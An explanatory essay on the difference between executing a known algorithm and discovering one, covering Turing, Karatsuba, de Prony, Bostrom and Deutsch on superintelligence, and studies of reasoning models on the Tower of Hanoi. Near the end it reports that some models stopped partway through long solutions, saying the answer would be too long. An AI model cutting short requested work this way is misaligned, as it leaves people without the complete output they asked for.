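# Executing a known algorithm versus discovering which algorithm to run

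## What a universal computer guarantees

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that leads from a question to its answer without requiring judgement. Long division is an algorithm, and so is a bank's routine for calculating compound interest. A person or machine can follow the instructions without understanding why they work, but someone had to devise them first. Execution means carrying out a procedure that is already available, whereas discovery means finding a procedure, representation or idea that solves a problem when nobody has supplied one.

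How much executing an algorithm differs from discovering one matters to the question of whether a mind could exceed a human one in anything besides speed and memory. Some people think it could not, because a person with pencil, paper and enough time can already carry out any computation. Others think a superior mind would be better at discovery, where more paper would not obviously help much. Both sides accept the same mathematical result from 1936.

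### The machine and its program

In 1936 the word "computer" still meant a person who calculated, and the English mathematician Alan Turing wanted to know what such a person could calculate at all. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936), he pictured the computer working on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book, and then removed everything inessential. A single strip of squares replaces the page. The stock of symbols is finite, because nobody could tell apart symbols that differed by arbitrarily little. The computer can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, just as few readers can see at once whether two long rows of nines have the same length. The computer also has only a finite number of states of mind. What happens next depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of mind.

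Turing offered a way to avoid relying on "state of mind", a term that might seem to hide something mysterious. Suppose the person computing does one step, leaves a note of instructions, goes away and forgets everything. The note has to explain how to do the next step and how to write the next note. If the work can go on like this, the symbols on the paper and the current note together hold everything essential to the calculation.

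A Turing machine is this arrangement without the person. It has a tape of squares, reads one square at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of conditions. For each condition and symbol, a table lists what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which condition comes next. Turing's first example has four conditions and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. It prints 0 and moves right, moves right again, prints 1 and moves right, moves right again, and then starts over.

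The table is itself a string of symbols. Turing turned the one for the alternating machine into a 47-digit number. Since a string of symbols can go on a tape, Turing designed a single machine that reads the description of any other machine from the start of its tape, looks up the line that applies at each step, and prints whatever the other machine would have printed. This is a universal computer, which can run any program if given that program and enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop is one, up to the limits of its memory.

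A universal computer takes its program as an input, and someone must supply it. Engineers understood this before any universal machine worked. Charles Babbage, the Victorian mathematician, spent decades on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that he never completed. His son Henry was once asked how to give the machine a question, and whether one writes it on paper and puts it in. He answered in *The Analytical Engine* that "the mathematician must first of all settle the operations", along with the quantities each operation applies to and their timing.

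*The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* summarizes Turing's argument as showing that a machine can do anything a person can do by following a definite method. The converse, that a person can do anything such a machine can do, is much easier to show. A person can read a machine's table, find the line that applies, write the symbol and move along one square. Anyone who can do that can run any program, including a chess program or a weather forecast, if they have unlimited time and paper and correct their mistakes. Real people tire, err and die, so a person is a universal computer only in principle.

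Universality therefore guarantees only that a computer can carry out a procedure if the procedure exists and the computer has it. Turing's own paper gives an example where this condition matters, a sequence of 0s and 1s that no single machine can print in full. Turing allowed that any given stretch of the sequence might be calculable, but after enough figures "an essentially new method is necessary" to get more. A universal computer could run each new method once it was supplied, but its universality would not help it find one.

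### Running, checking and finding

Suppose the task is to write 9,991 as the product of two smaller whole numbers. Someone who has the rule "divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each further prime in turn" only needs to follow it, and reaches 97 at the twenty-fifth division. Someone who is told that the answer is 97 times 103 only needs to check it with one multiplication. Someone with neither the rule nor the answer has to find a method.

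A checker is a procedure that reliably determines whether a proposed solution is right, so a universal computer can run one as it runs any other algorithm. It can find an algorithm only if the search can itself be written as a program. A crude search can be, since a computer with a checker could try every possible program until one passes, but the time this takes is a problem.

A representation is the way a problem is described, and it determines which moves a solver can consider. For example, a solver who rewrites 9,991 as 100² − 3² can factor it directly as (100 − 3) × (100 + 3) instead of trying divisors.

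### A method that waited for someone to find it

Multiplication is a cleaner example because both the date of the discovery and the size of the gain are known exactly. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two 1,024-digit numbers require 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 single-digit products, plus the additions. In 1960, Anatoly Karatsuba found a method that needs 59,049 single-digit products for the same numbers.

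The trick works on two-digit numbers already. Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* shows it on 12 × 34. Call the digits a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 4. The answer is

100 × ac + 10 × (ad + bc) + bd

and the school method works out all four products, ac, ad, bc and bd. But ad and bc matter only through their sum, and the sum is available more cheaply, since

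(a + b) × (c + d) = ac + (ad + bc) + bd.

Multiplying (a + b) by (c + d) and then subtracting ac and bd leaves ad + bc. For 12 × 34, ac = 3, bd = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21, so ad + bc = 21 − 3 − 8 = 10. The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408, found with three products instead of four.

For 47 × 86 the two sums are 11 and 14, and 11 × 14 is no longer a single-digit multiplication. The University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think* avoids this by using differences. Here (4 − 7) × (6 − 8) = 6, and adding the two products already worked out, 32 and 42, gives 80, which equals 4 × 6 + 7 × 8. Two digits never differ by more than 9, so every multiplication stays single-digit and the count is exact.

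On a single pair of digits the saving is trivial, but it grows because the letters can also stand for blocks of digits. Cutting each 1,024-digit number into two halves lets the same identity replace one large product with three products of 512-digit numbers. Each of those becomes three products of 256-digit numbers, and after ten halvings there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 products of single digits. Without the identity, each halving would give four products instead of three, for a total of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, the same as the school method.

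| Digits in each number | School method | Karatsuba's method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 59,049 | 17.8 |
| 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion | about 3.5 billion | 315 |

The counts leave out additions and bookkeeping, and Karatsuba's method needs more of both. Scientific American reports that Python therefore uses the school method until numbers reach about 630 digits, then switches to Karatsuba's. Beyond that point Karatsuba's advantage keeps growing, because doubling the length multiplies the school method's work by four and Karatsuba's by three. A clerk using the school method would still fall behind on long enough numbers, even if he worked faster by some fixed factor. At one product a second without stopping, and ignoring the additions, the 1,024-digit problem takes about twelve days by the school method and about sixteen and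 a half hours by Karatsuba's.

Andrey Kolmogorov had conjectured that the work of multiplying must grow as the square of the number of digits. Lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU (2019) date the conjecture to 1956. According to the University of Seville account, he reasoned that people had multiplied in much the same way for some 4,000 years and would have found a better method if one existed. He presented the conjecture at a seminar in Moscow in the autumn of 1960. Karatsuba, who was in the audience, set out to prove it and in less than a week found that the construction he had intended as a proof disproved it. He recalled that Kolmogorov was "very agitated", told the next meeting about the method, and then ended the seminar. Kolmogorov wrote up the result himself, and Karatsuba learned of the publication from the reprints. The two-page paper appeared as Karatsuba and Ofman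 (1962), *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers*.

The Conversation's *Multiplication of two numbers is easy, right?* calls Kolmogorov's reasoning an argument from ignorance. That is a little harsh, because a long and determined search that fails is some evidence that there is nothing to find. But hardly anyone had searched. Few people before the computer age had to multiply numbers with hundreds of digits, and even Gauss, who did a huge amount of calculation, didn't change the school method. So the 4,000 years without a faster method probably make the idea seem harder to find than it was. Once someone had asked exactly how much work multiplication requires, a student took a few days to answer Kolmogorov, which suggests that asking the question was a good part of the discovery.

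People could have executed the method in the meantime. It calls for adding, subtracting and multiplying digits, which a clerk in 1660 could do, and checking it would have taken a line of algebra. A universal computer in 1955 could have run it, just as today's computers can, but nobody had the program. In 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven described a still faster method, whose number of steps grows as n × log n for n digits. Today's computers may be able to run an even faster one that nobody has found. Most specialists suspect that none exists but, roughly like Kolmogorov, they have no proof.

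### De Prony's workshop

People could have executed Karatsuba's method centuries before he discovered it. In the 1790s, a French government project employed both the people who devised a method and the people who executed it. Revolutionary France was changing its measures to decimals, including the division of the circle, and wanted new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions, which saved astronomers and surveyors long calculations. Gaspard de Prony, an engineer who ran the national land survey, was put in charge. His orders were to produce the greatest monument to calculation ever conceived. In an 1824 speech, de Prony recalled working out that he would not live to finish the tables with existing methods, even improved ones (*Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*). Then he opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, read about the division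 of labour in pin-making, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

Charles Babbage described the result in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six of the best mathematicians in France chose a formula for each function that suited simple calculation by many people. They did almost no arithmetic themselves. Seven or eight skilled calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers, handed these out, and could check the answers without repeating, or even examining, all the work. Between sixty and eighty others filled in the tables using only addition and subtraction.

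A person can fill a table of logarithms by adding, and Babbage explains the principle with square numbers. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9 apart, and those gaps grow by 2 each time. A worker who is given the numbers 1, 3 and 2 can therefore continue the table indefinitely. The worker adds 1 and 3 to get 4, adds 3 and 2 to get the next gap, 5, then adds 4 and 5 to get 9, and so on. This requires no multiplication, and the worker need not know that the numbers are squares. The logarithms required more columns of differences, up to five for most of them, but the worker's task was of the same kind.

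The workshop produced about 2.3 million numbers in under two years. De Prony estimated that at most one in a hundred came from a formula. Workers calculated the rest by routine addition and subtraction, each doing 900 to 1,000 operations a day. Babbage wrote that nine in ten of these workers knew no further arithmetic, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than the better educated. De Prony had noticed the same thing. Neither man gives error counts, so the claim about mistakes is an impression, but it fits Turing's later assumption that a person doesn't need to understand a procedure to execute it.

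There was a lot of routine work, but de Prony could not give it to seventy people who could only add until somebody had found a procedure made of additions. Babbage remarks that the older ways of computing tables could not have been shared out like this. In an earlier letter about his own calculating engine, he estimated that a machine could take over the adding and cut the staff from ninety-six to twelve. He thought one or two mathematicians would then be enough, because the formulas had already been worked out and published.

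### Three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind might surpass human minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises the relevant chapter.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is strongest on tasks that split into parts.
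- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking, so that it can manage intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot.

De Prony could have made his workshop faster by hiring quicker adders, and increased its collective power by hiring more of them. Bostrom's notion of quality has a less obvious counterpart there. The mathematicians who chose the formulas come closest, but they were human too, and Bostrom means a gap more like the one between humans and other animals. According to the universality argument, humans can run any program, so minds can differ only in speed and memory, and no such gap can exist.

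## The argument that only speed and memory can differ between minds

The universality argument has two premises, and two conclusions drawn from them:

1. Thinking is a form of computation.
2. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation.
3. A person can therefore carry out any computation that a superior mind carries out.
4. The superior mind can therefore differ from the person only in speed and memory.

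If the argument works, Bostrom's quality superintelligence is only a speed superintelligence under a grander name.

Part of this argument comes from Bostrom, who wrote in note 14 to his chapter on the forms of superintelligence that humans can solve every computable problem, though very slowly, by working through the steps of a Turing machine. When the online reading group reached that chapter in October 2014, a participant cited the note and asked whether a quality superintelligence was then anything more than a much faster human.

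Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that making a system 10% faster shortens every task by about the same proportion, but improving the quality of its work can suddenly bring a particular task within reach. His example was cutting a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. Finding the best cut is hard, so programs look for a good one instead. Suppose a program guarantees a cut within 20% of the best, and someone needs one within 15%. Running the program faster doesn't help, but a program that guarantees a cut within 12% solves the problem.

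A defender of the universality argument can answer that the first program's owner could always have tried every possible cut. This is true, but a network of 300 points has about 10⁹⁰ possible cuts, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them a second would need about 10⁶⁴ years. The two programs do differ only in time, as the argument requires, but a difference in time can be too large for anyone to close by waiting or by buying faster machines.

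### Deutsch's two claims

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, has made the fullest case that no mind can be qualitatively beyond ours. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) considers the worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might think so well that humans would be like insects beside it. By AGI he means a program that can create understanding, as people do. He answers that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. "Hence human brains can think anything that AGIs can", he concludes, within limits of speed and memory that technology can equalise. People have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying, and he expects them to use whatever hardware makes AGIs fast.

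In *David Deutsch*, an interview for Patel's podcast, Patel asked why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. On hardware, Deutsch argued that the brain is a universal computer, so its only limits are speed and memory, and if somebody builds a machine that thinks faster, people can use the same machine to speed up their own thinking. On explanations, he thinks there are no concepts that humans are inherently unable to comprehend.

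The first half of the argument applies Turing's result to the brain. The second half is explanatory universality, the claim that people can create any explanation that can be created. Only this half concerns discovery. Every laptop is a universal computer, yet in 2019 Deutsch held that no program written so far could think, and that programs "have no idea what they are doing or why". So on his account a machine can be computationally universal and still be unable to create a single explanation.

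The same distinction comes up in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that starts from two passages in Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). One commenter objected that being able to compute something is different from understanding it. Another replied that the objection didn't apply to Deutsch, since he would hardly have needed a separate notion of a universal explainer if he thought universal computation was enough. This is a fair reading of Deutsch, but a further comment pointed out that if explanatory universality is a separate claim, Turing's result no longer supports it. People can't check the claim by looking for counterexamples either, because a counterexample would be an idea that no human could think of.

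### The two premises

Turing's analysis covers a person following a fixed method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists the usual conditions for such a method, including that it "demands no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" from whoever carries it out. The first premise covers all thinking, including the insight and ingenuity that this condition excludes, so a person could accept everything in Turing's paper and still reject the premise.

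There are decent grounds for accepting the premise that all thinking is computation, though. Rapaport argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance, as the proof about the halting problem has. (Turing's methods show that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.) The lack of a proof against the premise doesn't prove it true. Some people have suggested that the brain exploits quantum effects or undiscovered physics, but Deutsch writes in an article for the Oxford Martin School that he and most other researchers in the quantum theory of computation find this implausible as a source of the brain's special abilities. The premise is an assumption about physics and the brain, but a reasonable one,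 and many who believe in quality superintelligence share it, since they expect to build one out of computers.

A practical objection to the second premise is that people make too many mistakes. One member of the reading group had once emulated a Turing machine for a class, and came away thinking that even a massive team would struggle to do it. Christiano answered that people could organize the work to withstand errors. Suppose a clerk gets one step in twenty wrong. A calculation of a thousand steps would then almost never come out right. But if the clerk does every step nine times and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about one step in 30,000, and the whole calculation comes out right about 97% of the time. (This assumes that the errors are independent. A clerk who has misunderstood a rule will make the same mistake all nine times.) This takes nine times as much work, so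 the clerk's unreliability becomes a lack of speed, as we would expect from the universality argument.

Memory is more contentious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that a limit on memory limits which theories a person can entertain, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality. The reply was that people can add memory whenever they need it, for example by taking another sheet of paper. This seems right for executing an algorithm, because the clerk needs to see only a few symbols at a time. It is less clear for understanding a theory, which may require holding many of its parts in mind at once, and paper doesn't obviously help with that.

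### From running a mind to thinking its thoughts

If both premises are granted, the first conclusion follows. If a superior mind is a computation, a person who had its program could work through it by hand, though very slowly. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for every word or piece of a word it produces. A person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first word.

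The last step of the argument, from "a person can carry out the computation" to "the two can differ only in speed and memory", needs support that Turing did not provide. The person working through the program would end up with the superior mind's answers on paper, but might not understand them. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gave the example of the Ackermann function, which has a short definition but values that grow extremely fast. The fourth row of its table already contains a number with 19,729 digits. Given unlimited time and paper, the commenter could probably calculate A(5,5), which is vastly larger, by applying the definition repeatedly. This would have little to do with understanding the result, in the sense of fitting it into a picture of the world and knowing what to do with it.

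Another commenter said that in kindergarten they could already have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" on which computers run. In that sense, they could have carried out any computation. But they would have had no idea why anyone would do it, and could not have worked the rules out again after forgetting them. I would put weight on that last detail, but a defender of the argument can reply that the child grew up and did come to understand. The example shows that being able to run a program does not amount to understanding, but it leaves open whether humans could eventually understand everything.

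Deutsch relies on a remark by Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The same commenter accepted the remark but drew a different lesson from it. Einstein used his pencil as a memory aid and took the important points back into his head, where he could reason with them. Someone who multiplies numbers for 6,000 years takes almost nothing back, so any understanding belongs to the person and the paper together, if it belongs to anything.

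An objection to the universality argument is that someone must first find the superior mind's program. Defenders can answer that anyone able to build such a mind already has its program. If humans built the mind, they could indeed copy the program, study it, run it on their own computers, and perhaps one day connect it to their own brains. But they could have the program and know very little about how it works. People who train a neural network have all its parameters and may still be unable to explain how it reached a given idea. The answer also covers only minds that humans build, not one that other machines designed and kept to themselves or one that evolved on another planet. Even where the answer works best, humans equal the superior mind by running its program, which is executing a known algorithm rather than discovering one.

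### What supports explanatory universality

Deutsch's argument does not require anyone to simulate anything by hand if people can create every explanation themselves. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he defends the claim that they can against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that computers can make up for any lack of speed or memory in our brains. If our brains lack something that no amount of automation could supply, he argues, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He writes that anyone willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain might as well have kept the Greek myth of Persephone.

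I don't think the second option is as bad as Deutsch makes it sound. A world that humans could not explain could still have explanations. Chimpanzees don't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Likewise, the extraterrestrials in Rees's story have a good explanation, and nothing supernatural is happening.

In the interview, Deutsch gave Patel a better argument, that anyone who asserts a limit should explain why it exists. Patel asked what could falsify the theory that all interesting problems are soluble. Deutsch granted that it is a philosophical theory and "could not be proved wrong by experiment". He defended it on the ground that each proposed exception is a bad explanation. If someone says a problem is beyond us without explaining why, they could say the same of any problem. He compared such claims to the theory that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier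 and was reciting prepared lines. Where limits are real, he said, there is a working argument for them, as there is for mathematical propositions that nobody can prove or disprove. Even those need not stop people from understanding the world. If a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write down the function and study its properties, although they could not make all the predictions they wanted.

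This is a sensible rule for research. A scientist who gives up on a problem because it might be beyond the human mind learns nothing, and people have often been wrong about what could never be known. But the rule is weaker as evidence about minds. Lacking a good reason to believe in a particular limit does not give us a good reason to believe there are no limits. A creature with a real blind spot might well be unable to explain what it was missing, just as a chimpanzee could not give the account Deutsch asks for.

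Deutsch's answer to the chimpanzee example is that humans have crossed a threshold like one found in computing. A machine with too small a set of operations can do only certain jobs, but a slightly richer set makes it universal, and then there are no further kinds of computation to add. Deutsch thinks that humans gained the ability to explain through a similar jump. In the passages quoted in the LessWrong discussion, he is more cautious about this than some of his readers. His "guess" is that every AI will be a person, by which he means a general-purpose explainer. He allows that there may be other levels of universality in between, and says only that he will "tentatively assume" that a person's various abilities come together.

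The comparison with computers is also the least supported part of the argument. Turing could show that his machine was universal because he had defined exactly what a machine was. Nobody has defined an explanation precisely enough to prove anything similar, or written the program of a universal explainer. Deutsch appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create new knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. From this, Deutsch infers that every thinking being must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. Even if that is right, two minds could share this method while one made far better guesses.

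Rees could also reply that an alien brain might contain special hardware for certain concepts. Deutsch answered this in the interview, I think successfully, if the first premise holds. He imagined a person born without the part of the brain that produces love, or mathematical insight. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job. Special hardware is therefore not a permanent barrier, but the person still needs the device, and somebody has to work out what it should compute.

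### Differences that the argument leaves open

Patel challenged Deutsch with a survey that put between 21 and 24% of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these adults could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that in a group this large the cause had to be software, meaning the ideas and habits a person has acquired, rather than defective hardware. He said that someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would have to learn much of a culture before quantum computing made sense. He also thought it possible in principle to give an ape a human intellect by rewiring its neurons, though he considered doing so highly immoral.

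Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that, he said, correlate at about 0.8, close to the correlation between one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unmeasured trait that leads adults to treat them alike. That seems strained to me next to the simpler idea that genes affect how well brains work. But the universality argument can survive even if Deutsch is wrong about the twins, since inherited differences could be differences in speed and memory. His answer about software is a bigger problem for the argument, because if two people with equally good hardware can differ this much in what they can work out, then speed and memory are not the only things that separate minds. Deutsch has to hold that software differences are never permanent, because the person who is behind can always learn. This rules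 out a ceiling on human understanding, but it allows one mind to be far better at discovery than another for as long as the learning takes.

By Deutsch's own account, discovery can take very long. Unlimited horizons, he told Patel, do "not guarantee that we will get anywhere". Early humans, he writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, had brains adequate for thinking and used them to learn how to make clothes and campfires, but then almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames cultures that punished novelty so thoroughly that nobody in a typical generation invented anything. The details are conjecture, because there is no record of how prehistoric parents treated their children, but the long stasis is real. Similarly, he thinks that a hardening of theoretical physics, his own field, from the 1920s onwards held back quantum computers, which people might otherwise have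 invented in the 1930s.

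## The objection that following a procedure is not finding one

Critics of the universality argument object that a person can carry out a procedure only after someone has found it. Two people made this objection in October 2014, in the online discussion where Christiano answered the question about Bostrom's note 14.

Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, distinguished between an agent that could do any intellectual task by following the right procedure and one that can work out which procedure to follow. Most people could imitate a Turing machine if told how, but Grace doubted that they could arrange this themselves from where they are now.

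Sebastian Hagen, a participant, imagined a Dark Lord handing out a universal computer faster than physics seems to allow. A monkey given this computer would know what it wanted, starting with unlimited bananas, but would have no idea how to use the computer to get it. A human would be only somewhat better off, because they could think of a few good uses for it but often would not know which algorithms to run.

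The human owner is a better example than the monkey. A defender of the universality argument can say that the monkey was never a universal computer, because it can't follow a written program. The human already is one, and now has as much speed and memory as anyone could want. According to the argument, a superior mind could be ahead only in speed and memory, so this person should now be the equal of any mind, yet they still don't know what program to run.

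### Faster dogs and better brains

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, had raised a similar doubt about speed in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that the answer might be different if someone had cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. Unlike rewiring, extra speed leaves the program unchanged and only produces its results sooner.

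Bostrom argues for quality superintelligence in more detail. Humans are far ahead of other animals in language, planning and toolmaking, and he argues that neither speed nor numbers can fully explain the lead. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies, while small isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have most of the distinctively human abilities. Grace pointed out that even an isolated band inherits what many earlier generations worked out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the individual brain as well as Bostrom's argument requires.

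He also considers people of normal general intelligence who lack one particular ability, such as recognising faces. Some abilities therefore seem to need specialised circuitry, and there may be useful kinds that no human has. In the reading group, Hagen mentioned the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion of a brain region that would model computer code as our visual system models a scene. Programmers have only a rough idea of what their code will do, so they have to test it. A mind that could see at a glance what a program would do could discard most bad procedures without running them.

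All these comparisons with animals have the same weakness as the monkey example. They show that brain organisation matters a great deal among creatures that can't run arbitrary programs. Deutsch thinks humans have crossed a threshold that other animals have not, so he could accept this and still deny that organisation sets any limit above the threshold. To answer him, the critics need a case in which both minds are above the threshold and run at the same speed.

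### Einstein's brain in a book

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described most of a procedure for answering questions as Einstein would in his 1981 dialogue *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain*. Achilles and the Tortoise discuss an enormous book that records Einstein's brain as it was on the day he died. Each neuron has a page, with numbers that determine how it responds to signals from other neurons and how those responses change with use. A reader could convert a spoken question into signals, follow them from page to page, update the numbers, and convert the result back into speech, which would be Einstein's answer.

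Suppose the question is an unsolved physics problem, and the right answer comes out after millions of years. The reader, like anyone who simulates a better mind by hand, need not have understood any of it, and the book did nothing while it was on the shelf. Hofstadter thinks a mind is a pattern that any suitable material can carry, so his natural answer is that the insight belongs to the whole process, reader and book together.

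The same reader could instead follow a book that records the brain of a competent physicist who would never have solved the problem. This book has as many pages, and the reader works at the same pace with the same supply of paper, but no solution comes out. Both physicists were human and, in principle, universal computers, so the difference lies in what the books contain.

A defender of the universality argument might reply that a book's contents are a kind of memory, so the two cases do differ in memory. That would make the argument trivially true, because any two programs for the same computer, such as a beginner's chess program and a champion's, differ in what its memory contains. The argument was interesting because "memory" meant capacity, which anyone can increase by buying more paper, though someone still has to find the right thing to write on it.

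### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace made a similar distinction in 1843, in the notes to her translation of an article about Babbage's Analytical Engine. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and could follow an analysis but not anticipate a mathematical truth. Her remark fits the lower ranks of de Prony's workshop equally well, because while they were adding, those workers could produce only what the mathematicians had known how to order.

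In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark doesn't rule out a machine that thinks for itself. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated such a machine. Lovelace had no reason to expect this from the evidence available to her. Turing also considered the weaker complaint that machines never surprise us. They surprised him often, he wrote, mostly because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what to expect. He thought the complaint rested on a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that a mind which learns a fact sees all its consequences at once, which would leave no merit in working them out.

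This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a machine following rules can't discover anything. It doesn't show that every rule-following machine can discover things, because it applies only to a machine with a "suitable program". Turing knew this, and spent the last part of the paper on where the program might come from. He proposed writing a simple program like a child's mind and then educating it. Finding a good child program would resemble evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would help.

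### One transformer for every computable function

*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of Turing's 1936 result for the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It showed that a single transformer of fixed size can compute every computable function if someone gives it the right prompt, or input text.

They designed this transformer by hand to act as an interpreter. The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes. Its commands move along a tape, write 0 or 1, jump to another command depending on the symbol in view, or halt. The transformer writes out a record of each step and uses that record to work out what is on the tapes. A computation that takes a Turing machine t steps takes the transformer at most on the order of t × log t steps, so it is a reasonably efficient universal computer.

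The theorem shows that a single transformer can compute any computable function, given a prompt that may depend on the function but not on the input. The proof shows how to turn a program for the function into a prompt, but not how to find the program. As with Babbage's engine, the mathematician must first work out the operations. The theorem also leaves open whether training would produce such a transformer, since Qiu and colleagues constructed theirs and assumed exact arithmetic.

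A prompt that produces the correct answer can exist without helping anyone find that answer. Suppose a yes-or-no question is one that no mathematician has settled. Printing "yes" and printing "no" are both computable, and one of them is correct, so the theorem guarantees a prompt that makes the transformer print the correct answer. Anyone could write both prompts in a minute and still know no more about the question than before.

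### Having the algorithm and failing to follow it

If following and finding are separate abilities, a system might also have a procedure and fail to carry it out. Researchers at Apple reported something like this in June 2025, using the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

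The standard algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi moves all the disks except the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. It moves the smaller stacks in the same way. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes an even more mechanical rule in a prompt. When the move number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right, determines which disk to move. The twelfth move is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disk.

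Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate work before they answer. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at around eight, and with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. The researchers then put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to execute it. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues found this notable because devising a solution should take far more computation than executing one.

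*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the results as further evidence that such models can't reason reliably beyond the range of their training. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. Some models had stopped partway through a list of moves, saying that the pattern continues and the answer would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote a correct one in almost every trial, though there were too few trials for a firm result. Lawsen also noticed that another of the puzzles, about crossing a river, has no solution at the larger sizes, which is why the models had scored zero on them.

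According to The Decoder, Lawsen's paper, written largely by Claude Opus, was never a serious rebuttal. Its point about the river puzzle is still right, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes it too. The Decoder also quotes Lawrence Chan, who asked why anyone should judge a language model without the code interpreter that ordinary chatbots have. Chan's objection is fair if the question is what AI systems can do. But a model that writes a program and passes it to an interpreter leaves the execution to something else, as de Prony's mathematicians did, so the result is still weak evidence of how well the model itself follows a procedure.

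Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, ran the puzzle on six models without supplying the algorithm. Their results for three of them were:

| Disks | Moves needed | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 74% | 82% | 83% |
| 8 | 255 | 41% | 55% | 61% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 4% |

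They put 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures down to stopping early with a complaint about length, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's. (The bottom row is a poor test of the Claude models. By the paper's own estimate of 25 tokens a move, a full answer would take them about 102,000 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes, and their limit was 64,000.)

A small, steady error rate would produce much the same fall in accuracy, even though the fall looks like a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n moves right with probability pⁿ. The results for o4-mini at seven, eight and ten disks all correspond to between 1.5 and 2 errors per thousand moves, a rate few people would beat if they wrote out the 1,023 moves for ten disks by hand.

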